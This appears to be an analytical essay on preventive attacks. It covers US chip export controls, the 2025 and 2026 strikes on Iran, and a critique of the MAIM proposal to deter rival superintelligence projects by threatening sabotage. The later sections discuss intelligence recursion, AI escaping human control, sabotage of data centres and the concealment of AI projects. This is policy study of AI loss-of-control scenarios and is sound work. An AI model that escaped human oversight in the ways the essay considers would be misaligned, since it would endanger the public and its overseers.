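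The Chinese government had also found it easier to give Chinese chipmakers money than to find them customers. Before October 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to use inferior domestic ones. The controls gave them a reason, and Beijing later reduced their choice further by restricting imports itself. China's ambition to make its own chips therefore predated the controls, but the controls probably did a good deal to create the market for them. Shortly before leaving office, Raimondo herself said that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand" and that American investment in innovation mattered more.

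### Allies and the countries in between

American controls on chipmaking equipment would have failed if Japanese and Dutch companies had supplied the equipment instead. In January 2023 the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed in private to restrict some of their own sales, and they published rules later that year. Neither country's rules named China, and the Dutch trade minister had said that her country would not simply copy the American measures. The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes how the American revision of October 2023 brought the three countries' rules closer together. In December 2024 the United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some of its rules covering foreign-made products.

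They cooperated without fully accepting the American explanation. In September 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the restrictions looked more and more economically motivated, and that it was becoming harder to argue they were about national security. ASML had a commercial interest in the question, since it was losing sales.

The AI Diffusion Rule caused wider offence because it ranked friendly countries. Its middle group included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. The European Commission said the European Union should be able to buy American chips without limits because the bloc was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Protests from partners and the industry helped persuade the Trump administration to drop the rule. The administration then negotiated separate deals, including large sales to Saudi Arabia and the United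 Arab Emirates.

The 2026 rule mainly affects countries that have tried to do business with both the United States and China. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore had grown quickly, partly by serving Chinese customers, and American officials suspected companies there of passing chips on to China. Stan mentions one of them, Megaspeed of Singapore. These countries now need American permission to buy chips. They also face penalties, including import restrictions and a lower status in US export rules, if the United States decides that they tolerate evasion. China's complaint about interference with other countries' trade was meant for them as well as for Washington.

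Some governments had already tried to satisfy the United States. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands had won exemptions by adopting their own controls, but Malaysia was on the list in November 2026 despite its permit rule.

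## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and the war of 2026

While the United States was using regulations to limit China's access to chips, it joined Israel in bombing Iran to keep the country from getting a nuclear weapon. Israel began the first campaign in June 2025, and it lasted twelve days. Iran's retaliation was limited. The United States and Israel attacked together on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. The war that followed had not ended in December.

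### Twelve days in June 2025

By early 2025 Iran had gone far beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. American intelligence agencies judged that it could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days. They also judged that its leaders had not decided to build a bomb, and that Iran would need at least a year to fit one to a missile. American and Iranian negotiators held several rounds of talks that spring without reaching an agreement.

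On 12 June the IAEA's 35-member board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Nineteen states voted for the finding, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against it, and 11 abstained. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the negotiators were due to meet again.

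Israeli aircraft hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, nuclear facilities at Isfahan and the unfinished reactor at Arak. They also hit missile bases, air defences and the homes of commanders and scientists. An official who briefed the UN Security Council that day cited Iranian reports that at least four top generals and three leading nuclear scientists had been killed. By an Israeli count, Israel killed at least 14 scientists during the campaign.

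Israel told the Council that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Most states have never accepted this kind of last-chance argument. Israel also argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict because Iran had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. If they were, Israel did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. Lawyers disputed both claims. An essay in the legal journal Just Security sets out the view of Marko Milanovic, who called the operation almost certainly illegal because Iran had not begun an attack and was not about to.

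Israel had no bombs that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain. On 22 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The United States told the UN Security Council that it was defending Israel and that its action was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, but President Trump asked online the same day why there wouldn't be one.

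### How far the strikes set Iran back

Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Within days, journalists obtained a preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that estimated the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by many years, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

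These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Iran could restart a few surviving centrifuges in a small hall fairly quickly, while replacing an industrial plant would take years. Killing scientists might delay work on the bomb itself, but outsiders have little evidence of how much. The attackers also had an interest in describing the raids as a success.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its enriched uranium. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what one bomb requires, so with further enrichment the stock would be enough for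 about ten. If most of it survived, Iran has kept the part of its programme that took the longest to produce and is the easiest to hide.

### A limited reply and a divided audience

Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel over the twelve days and killed about 30 people there. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. Iran's response to the United States was much milder. On 23 June, after warning Qatar, it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base there, and did little damage. Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel that evening.

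Some observers took Iran's restraint in June 2025 for weakness. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that it was strategy, and that Iran was holding back its stronger options while it studied how American and Israeli missile defences worked. The damage Iran did in 2026 supports this reading, because it suggests that Iran could have done more in 2025. But Iran had just lost many of its commanders and missile launchers in June 2025, and it had eight months to rebuild before the 2026 war, so weakness could also explain its restraint.

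Governments in the region mostly sided with Iran in June 2025. Twenty-one Arab and Muslim states signed an Egyptian-led statement condemning Israel's attack. Reactions to the American strikes were more cautious. *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (Rosman, 2025) describes mostly alarm and calls for restraint. Iraq condemned the American strikes. Saudi Arabia, which had condemned Israel's attack, expressed only "deep concern" about America's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The difference in wording probably reflects Saudi Arabia's dependence on American protection more than any difference between the two sets of strikes.

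Western governments either sympathised with the strikes or avoided judging them. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work for all of us". Britain told the Security Council that Iran's programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted to alleviate it and that Britain had not taken part. An essay in Just Security points out that Britain carefully avoided calling the strikes unlawful in that statement.

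Of the states that spoke at the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American attack was legal. Only Israel clearly supported it, and several other speakers mainly repeated that Iran must not have a bomb. The Council passed no resolution. The United States could veto any text and, unlike in 1981, was one of the attackers.

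The IAEA's members also treated the attackers more gently than they had treated Israel in 1981. In September 2025 Iran, Russia, China and a few others proposed that the agency's general conference prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities. The United States lobbied against the draft, and its sponsors withdrew it before a vote. In November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium without delay. The resolution put pressure only on Iran, although Grossi had said in June that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility.

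### The attack of 28 February 2026

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used the penalty clause of the 2015 deal, and UN sanctions returned in late September 2025. Iran's currency collapsed, protests spread in December, and in January Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump threatened to intervene on the protesters' behalf and assembled the largest American force in the region since 2003. In February he told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which was hard to reconcile with his claim eight months earlier that the programme had been destroyed.

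The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled since 1989, and other senior officials. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists Revolutionary Guard command centres, air defences, missile and drone launch sites and airfields among the targets. The attackers also hit nuclear facilities, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Statement on the Recent Developments in the Middle East* (2026), but these were no longer the main target.

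The US State Department's legal defence of the war, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), gave four aims: to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, and its navy "and other security infrastructure", and to ensure that it never has nuclear weapons. Trump went further, calling the strikes "the single greatest chance for the Iranian people to take back their Country", as quoted in the Indiana newspaper The Republic.

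Most of the 2026 war was not capability denial. Iran already had its missiles and navy, so destroying them was an attempt to defeat its forces, and Trump also invited Iranians to overthrow their government. The war is therefore evidence of what can happen when the attacker adds other aims to capability denial, but it cannot show how a state responds to a strike on a weapons programme alone.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab states that hosted them. CSIS's *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* shows that within 24 hours it was also hitting civilian targets. During the war it also struck data centres in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The head of the International Energy Agency said the disruption was already worse than the oil crises of the 1970s. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait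 and Bahrain later attacked Iran in return.

A ceasefire in April reduced the fighting, but the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war. The agreement broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. By November they were talking quietly again (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the blockade continued.

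### Why Iran held back once and not twice

| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Nuclear plants, missile forces, commanders and scientists | The supreme leader, command centres, missile forces |
| American aims | Stop the nuclear programme | Also destroy missiles and the navy, and encourage an uprising |
| Iran's position at home | Repressive but stable | Mass protests weeks earlier |
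| Reply to the United States | One attack on a base, with warning | Repeated attacks on bases, host states and shipping |
| Length | 12 days | More than nine months |

The threat to the regime is the most common explanation for the difference. A government has much less reason to save its strength when it expects to fall than when it expects to lose only an enrichment plant. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘Unconditional Escalation’ Marks Iran’s Shifting Deterrence Strategy* reports that Iranian leaders saw the 2026 war as a threat to the Islamic Republic's existence. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, adds that the war was not existential for the Gulf states. Iran could therefore hope they would press for peace before it had to give in.

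Killing senior Iranians was not enough to produce this response. Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders on the first day of the June 2025 campaign, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the campaign could bring down the regime. But American officials told reporters at the time that Trump had rejected an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei. Iran's leaders could still believe that the United States, the stronger of their two enemies, would stop after bombing the nuclear sites.

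Iran's leaders may also have concluded that their restraint in the first round invited the second attack, since Iran had retaliated mildly and was attacked again within nine months. CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy* contrasts the "choreographed end" of the June fighting with what followed, and notes that Iran signalled before the 2026 war that it would not repeat the earlier pattern. Khamenei's death therefore cannot be the whole cause of the harsher response, which Iran had announced while he was alive.

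That announcement does not settle which explanation is right, because Iran's leaders already feared for the regime when they made it. *The US–Israel War on Iran*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes how they saw the June strikes, the return of UN sanctions and Trump's support for the protesters as parts of one campaign. If so, by February they no longer distinguished an attack on the nuclear programme from an attack on the regime. The two rounds differed in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. The fear of overthrow probably explains the scale of Iran's retaliation, and the experience of June explains why it came so quickly.

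It is therefore hard for a denier to convince targets more than once that its aims are limited. In June 2025 the United States said it was attacking only a nuclear programme, and Iran behaved as if it believed this. After February 2026, Iran or any other target has good reason to treat a strike on a programme as the possible first stage of a larger attack.

### How other governments judged the second round

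International lawyers were more critical of the 2026 attack than of the June 2025 strikes. The earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which weakened any claim in 2026 that a nuclear threat was imminent. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus that the 2026 operation was unlawful. That consensus included Michael Schmitt, an American expert who had been open to the view that Israel's June 2025 campaign was lawful.

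Many Western governments nevertheless tolerated or supported the attack. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania backed it within hours. Merz said "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation broke international rules but called it justified for global security. Spain was the first EU member to oppose it strongly, and Italy later called it unlawful too. France questioned its legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation.

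An essay in Just Security compares these reactions to the view many governments took of NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, that it was illegal but legitimate. The essay attributes the mild response partly to the massacre of protesters in January and partly to Iran's threats against its neighbours.

Fear of the United States is another possible reason. An Associated Press report carried by PBS says many governments did not comment directly on the first strikes, perhaps because of Trump, but condemned Iran's retaliation. Russia accused the attackers of "hiding behind" the nuclear issue to pursue regime change. China also condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both sides. WRVO's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also condemned both sides.

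Lists compiled from official statements show more governments opposing the American and Israeli attack than supporting it, with most taking no clear side. The totals depend on whether the compiler counts phrases such as "deep concern" as opposition. Votes are easier to count:

- In March 2026 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026) records that it condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan "in the strongest terms". The resolution did not mention the strikes that had started the war.
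- A Russian draft, which called for an end to the fighting without naming any party, failed the same day, as Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, reported. Middle East Eye lists China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia in favour and Latvia and the United States against, with nine abstentions.

Pakistan and Somalia voted for both texts, so voting against Iran's attacks did not necessarily mean supporting the war. The 135 countries that co-sponsored Resolution 2817, the most for any Council draft according to JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations*, did not necessarily support the war either. They were objecting to missiles fired at states that had not started it.

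Iran had squandered much of the sympathy it received in June 2025. Bahrain denounced Israel's attack at the time, but nine months later it introduced the resolution against Iran. As Iran's retaliation widened, other governments talked less about the attack that had provoked it. Iraq hardly retaliated in 1981 and did not lose sympathy in this way.

The public was more critical of the attackers than many governments were. In a University of Maryland poll in July 2026, 39 percent of Americans thought the United States and Israel had violated international law by starting the war, and 19 percent disagreed. The rest had no clear opinion.

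### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025 the IAEA could at least measure Iran's declared stock of uranium. Its guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, and the inspectors left. Iranian officials accused Grossi, the agency's director general, of giving Israel a pretext with his reports. Iran agreed to new terms for inspections in September, but declared them void in November after a resolution by the agency's board.

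By November 2026 Iran had not admitted inspectors to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. In a letter described by the Associated Press, Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening "further acts of armed aggression" against its nuclear facilities. It also promised to resume full inspections when conditions allowed.

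The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the board met that month. In the joint statement that Murphy quotes, they said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. That may be true, but Iran objected on security grounds. An inspector who finds the missing uranium must report its location, which American and Israeli planners would want to know. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect its secrets. Iraq had made a similar complaint about UNSCOM, with good reason.

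Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also what one would expect if it were hiding uranium to make a bomb. The bombing gave it a respectable reason to refuse, whether it was frightened or cheating.

The enrichment plant at Isfahan is the clearest example of what the IAEA lost. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing first. The visit would at least have shown them where the plant was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. The agency does not know the exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside.

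Another attack is easier to justify when less is known about Iran's nuclear programme. When Trump said in February 2026 that Iran had restarted it, no inspectors were at the bombed sites to confirm or refute him. The June 2025 strikes destroyed centrifuges but greatly increased the uncertainty that Debs and Monteiro argue makes such preventive wars possible.

### Iran's argument over a bomb

For two decades Iranian officials cited a religious ruling by Khamenei against nuclear weapons as proof that Iran did not want them. The ruling was never an absolute barrier. In 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said Iran would have to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened. That October a group of lawmakers asked for a review of the doctrine. After the June 2025 strikes, members of parliament threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

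Khamenei, who issued the ruling, has died, and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him. Iran's government still describes its programme as peaceful. Grossi has said that having enough uranium for ten bombs does not mean Iran has a weapon, and nobody has published proof that Iran's new leaders have ordered one.

Whether Iran has decided to build a bomb is harder to establish than the arguments for and against it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Iran used to rely for deterrence on allied armed groups, on missiles and drones, and on its ability to build a bomb if it chose. None of these prevented the attacks, so supporters of a bomb can argue that only a finished weapon will. North Korea made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. The argument against is that trying to build a bomb could provoke another attack before Iran had a weapon to deter it. Israel has also repeatedly found and killed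 the people who would have to build one.

Polls do not establish whether most Iranians want nuclear weapons. In a 2024 telephone survey, about 69 percent favoured having them. In September 2025 GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, surveyed more than 30,000 Iranians online, and 49 percent opposed developing them. The difference may be due to the survey methods rather than to people changing their minds after the bombing. Iranians may be afraid to contradict their government on the telephone, and those who volunteer for an online survey may be more critical of the government than most people.

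More of GAMAAN's respondents also blamed their own government for the June war (44 percent) than blamed Israel (33 percent). If those figures are even roughly right, a large part of the Iranian public did not share its government's view of the strikes as simple aggression. Both surveys predate the 2026 war, which lasted much longer and killed many more Iranians.

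## The proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, three Americans proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor, which gave Iraq no reciprocal right to strike, MAIM would make each major power both denier and target.

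### How MAIM would work

According to the proposal, a state on the verge of superintelligence will frighten its rivals because it might use the AI to develop weapons that nobody else can resist, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. An essay by the RAND analyst Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the proposal's conclusion that other states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" before a rival can use superintelligence against them.

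They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow until rivals could not catch up. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so governments cannot assume it will never happen.

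The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with it, then openly launch cyberattacks on it. Missile strikes on data centres would be among the last steps. Each step is a warning that the next may follow, and the time between steps gives both sides a chance to negotiate.

Several measures are meant to keep these threats from causing a war:

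- States would tell each other which AI projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond.
- Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Rivals would learn to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, at first by spying and later through inspections and checks on where chips are.
- States would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that only extreme force could stop them.

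A basic version of MAIM needs no treaty, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed it, argues that it already partly exists. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs a forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects with a recommendation that they should, though either could be right without the other.

MAIM is only one of three parts of the strategy. Mazarr summarizes the other two as stopping the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities such as advanced chips, and preventing others from reaching superintelligence first. A Chinese official reading the whole paper would find both a mutual threat of sabotage and a plan for the United States to stay ahead.

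### Which side is the aggressor

Days after the proposal was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the bid for superintelligence better. In their view, a state seeking total dominance threatens everyone else's survival, and a rival that disrupts the attempt is defending itself. They write that pursuing such dominance "can be considered an act of war".

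The argument for sabotage resembles the one Israel made in 1981 and 2025, that a state may strike before a dangerous enemy becomes too strong to stop. Most governments rejected Israel's argument both times. The original paper called the sabotage "preventive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but preemption usually means acting against an imminent attack, and no attack was imminent in either case.

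The proposal makes one new argument, which is that an AI that escaped human control could harm the allies of the state that built it, whereas an Iraqi bomb would mainly have threatened Iraq's enemies. Third parties might therefore have their own reasons to want a reckless project stopped, and a state that sabotaged it could plausibly claim to be protecting them.

No treaty forbids states from building superintelligence. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so their attackers could at least accuse them of breaking that promise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard companies training AI models as normal business, while missile strikes on data centres are "beyond the pale". By the *Tallinn Manual*'s reasoning, even a cyberattack would be a use of force if it physically damaged a data centre. The saboteur would therefore probably be the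 first to break the law.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change, but governments have been slow to accept preventive attacks even on nuclear plants.

The saboteur's own AI programme would affect how others judged the sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Such an offer would be much better evidence of defensive motives than a claim of self-defence.

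### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently. Under mutual assured destruction, two nuclear powers each keep enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the other in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching an attack | Seeking dominance through AI |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the capability exists |
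| What each side may keep | Its nuclear weapons | AI below a disputed threshold |
| What must survive or stay exposed | Weapons for striking back must survive | AI projects must stay exposed |

Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while nuclear peace depended on neither being able to gain by doing so. A nuclear power can tolerate its enemy's arsenal indefinitely and needs to act only if missiles are on their way. Under MAIM, a government must decide whether a rival's research has gone too far, even though nothing violent has happened. That makes MAIM closer to the Begin doctrine, extended to every great power, than to nuclear deterrence.

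Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They describe the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid and say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They also hope only to delay dangerous projects for some years while states develop better ways to verify limits. But without the comparison, decades of nuclear peace are no evidence that MAIM would be stable. The closest precedents are then the attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had mixed results at best.

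Their point about attribution also conflicts with another part of the plan. They want early, mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. If the saboteur denies responsibility, the target may not know who sent the signal or what would satisfy them. If the saboteur admits it, the target's leaders face more pressure to retaliate.

### Whether sabotage would deter

*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. Rehman and colleagues doubt that sabotage is a large enough penalty. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that defies it and is attacked loses much the same thing, so it may as well continue the programme.

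The threat of sabotage may not deter a state that would lose only its project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and a rival's sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is better than giving up. To be deterred, the state must expect a successful attack to make it lose more than 2.5 on top of the project, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. That extra loss could be wasted investment, damage to the wider economy or a risk of war. Milder and more precise sabotage is easier to defend as proportionate, but it deters less because it adds less to the state's losses.

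Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a recursion, and its defiance would show others what it intended. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a rival down, as earlier sabotage campaigns did.

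The threat would also affect the two sides unequally. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If each side wrecked the other's best project, the leader would lose more, so a threat to answer sabotage in kind would do little to restrain the state that is behind. In 2026 the leader is the United States, so MAIM would mainly protect China from American dominance. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to reshape the world order.

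### Judging a rival's progress

Under MAIM, each state has to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that states could know this. Satellites can find data centres but cannot detect better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than leading American companies. Progress may come in sudden bursts, and it happens in many laboratories at once. States also have an incentive to hide their progress or spread false information about it.

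Arnold worries that a state might miss a rival's real bid for superintelligence, or might attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service, because the rival had been buying a lot of chips.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies detect this 90 percent of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when no rival is close. In 1,000 such years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever rivals are rarely close and warnings are unreliable.

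Even with perfect information, a state might not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a rival approaches superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive earlier in some fields than in others.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

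The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If hackers shut down a power grid, the outage is obvious, and the only doubt is whether it was serious enough to cross a red line. A recursion would happen inside a company's data centres, and its early stages might look much like ordinary research with AI tools. Delaney calls this red line "quite fuzzy and continuous", though he also thinks ambiguous threats can deter.

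According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that it would take months or years by most projections, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

They also argue that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, since states would misread each other's progress whether or not anyone had written a theory of sabotage. That is a fair point about the uncertainty, but a government that has publicly promised to act at a certain point, and has prepared the means, will find it harder to wait when the evidence is ambiguous.

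### A final dash or a hidden project

A threat of sabotage can also encourage the target to hurry. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. The closer it came, the more reason it would have to hurry. Arnold describes how fear could then escalate, because each side expects the other to attack if a breakthrough seems near, and so has a reason to attack first.

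Concealment is the slower alternative. After the Osirak raid, Iraq moved its nuclear work into ordinary-looking buildings, and Iran later put centrifuges under a mountain. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a threatened AI developer could likewise build underground data centres, or train one model across many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects would be difficult to protect from sabotage. Leading AI models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily bury them. Protecting these data centres would delay the project and add to its cost. This seems right for today's methods, but that may change if developers learn to train models with less hardware or across data centres that are far apart. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power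 concentrated anyway. That would be a substantial arms control agreement, and two states that trusted each other enough to sign it would have less need for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This inference is doubtful, because a state that only feared attack would do the same. AI companies also have ordinary reasons for security. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe protection at most laboratories as "remarkably lax", and anyone responsible for a powerful model would want to keep it from criminals and terrorists.

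### When only missiles are left

If a target protected its networks well enough, its rival could no longer rely on hackers or covert interference and would have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. Rehman and colleagues thought that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so they did not find the threat credible.

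Lesser attacks might also be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might also assume it was bluffing.

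Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the lower steps of the ladder to avoid this choice. They argue that a rival would have many options short of missiles, because today's AI projects are exposed to theft and interference and depend on supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years. But they concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They therefore argue for leaving AI projects vulnerable, since a state that can still sabotage a project has less reason to bomb it.

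Keeping projects vulnerable would be hard. Mueller points out that American AI belongs to several private companies and has much built-in redundancy. Delaney adds that a government that favoured MAIM would have to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal, which conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

A state might steal a rival's AI model instead of sabotaging it. In the same reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing a model counts as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim would still have its model and would have no damage to retaliate for. But a thief with far less computing power could not make full use of the model, and Delaney thinks this could leave China behind even if it had copies of the best American systems.

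### Preparations that look like an attack

To make its threats believable, a state would have to prepare sabotage in advance. A rival that discovered these preparations would have to decide whether they were a precaution or the start of an attack. Rehman and colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

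Spying poses a similar problem, because MAIM requires each side to tolerate some espionage, and Arnold notes that an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too. An intruder with secret access to a computer system may also be able to damage it. Because the United States spied through UN inspections in Iraq, a government would have good reason to fear an inspector in its data centres.

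Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to attack it, because that is their job, and that MAIM adds only communication and rules. They are probably right that the preparations would exist without MAIM. Rules would help most if both sides believed that sabotage would stop once a project was back within limits, but Iran's experience in 2025 and 2026 gives them reason to doubt this.

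Mueller points out that a state cannot both protect its AI as well as possible and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Clear communication would not remove this trade-off. He and several colleagues prefer to rely more on resilience, as *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes.

### How likely the whole sequence is

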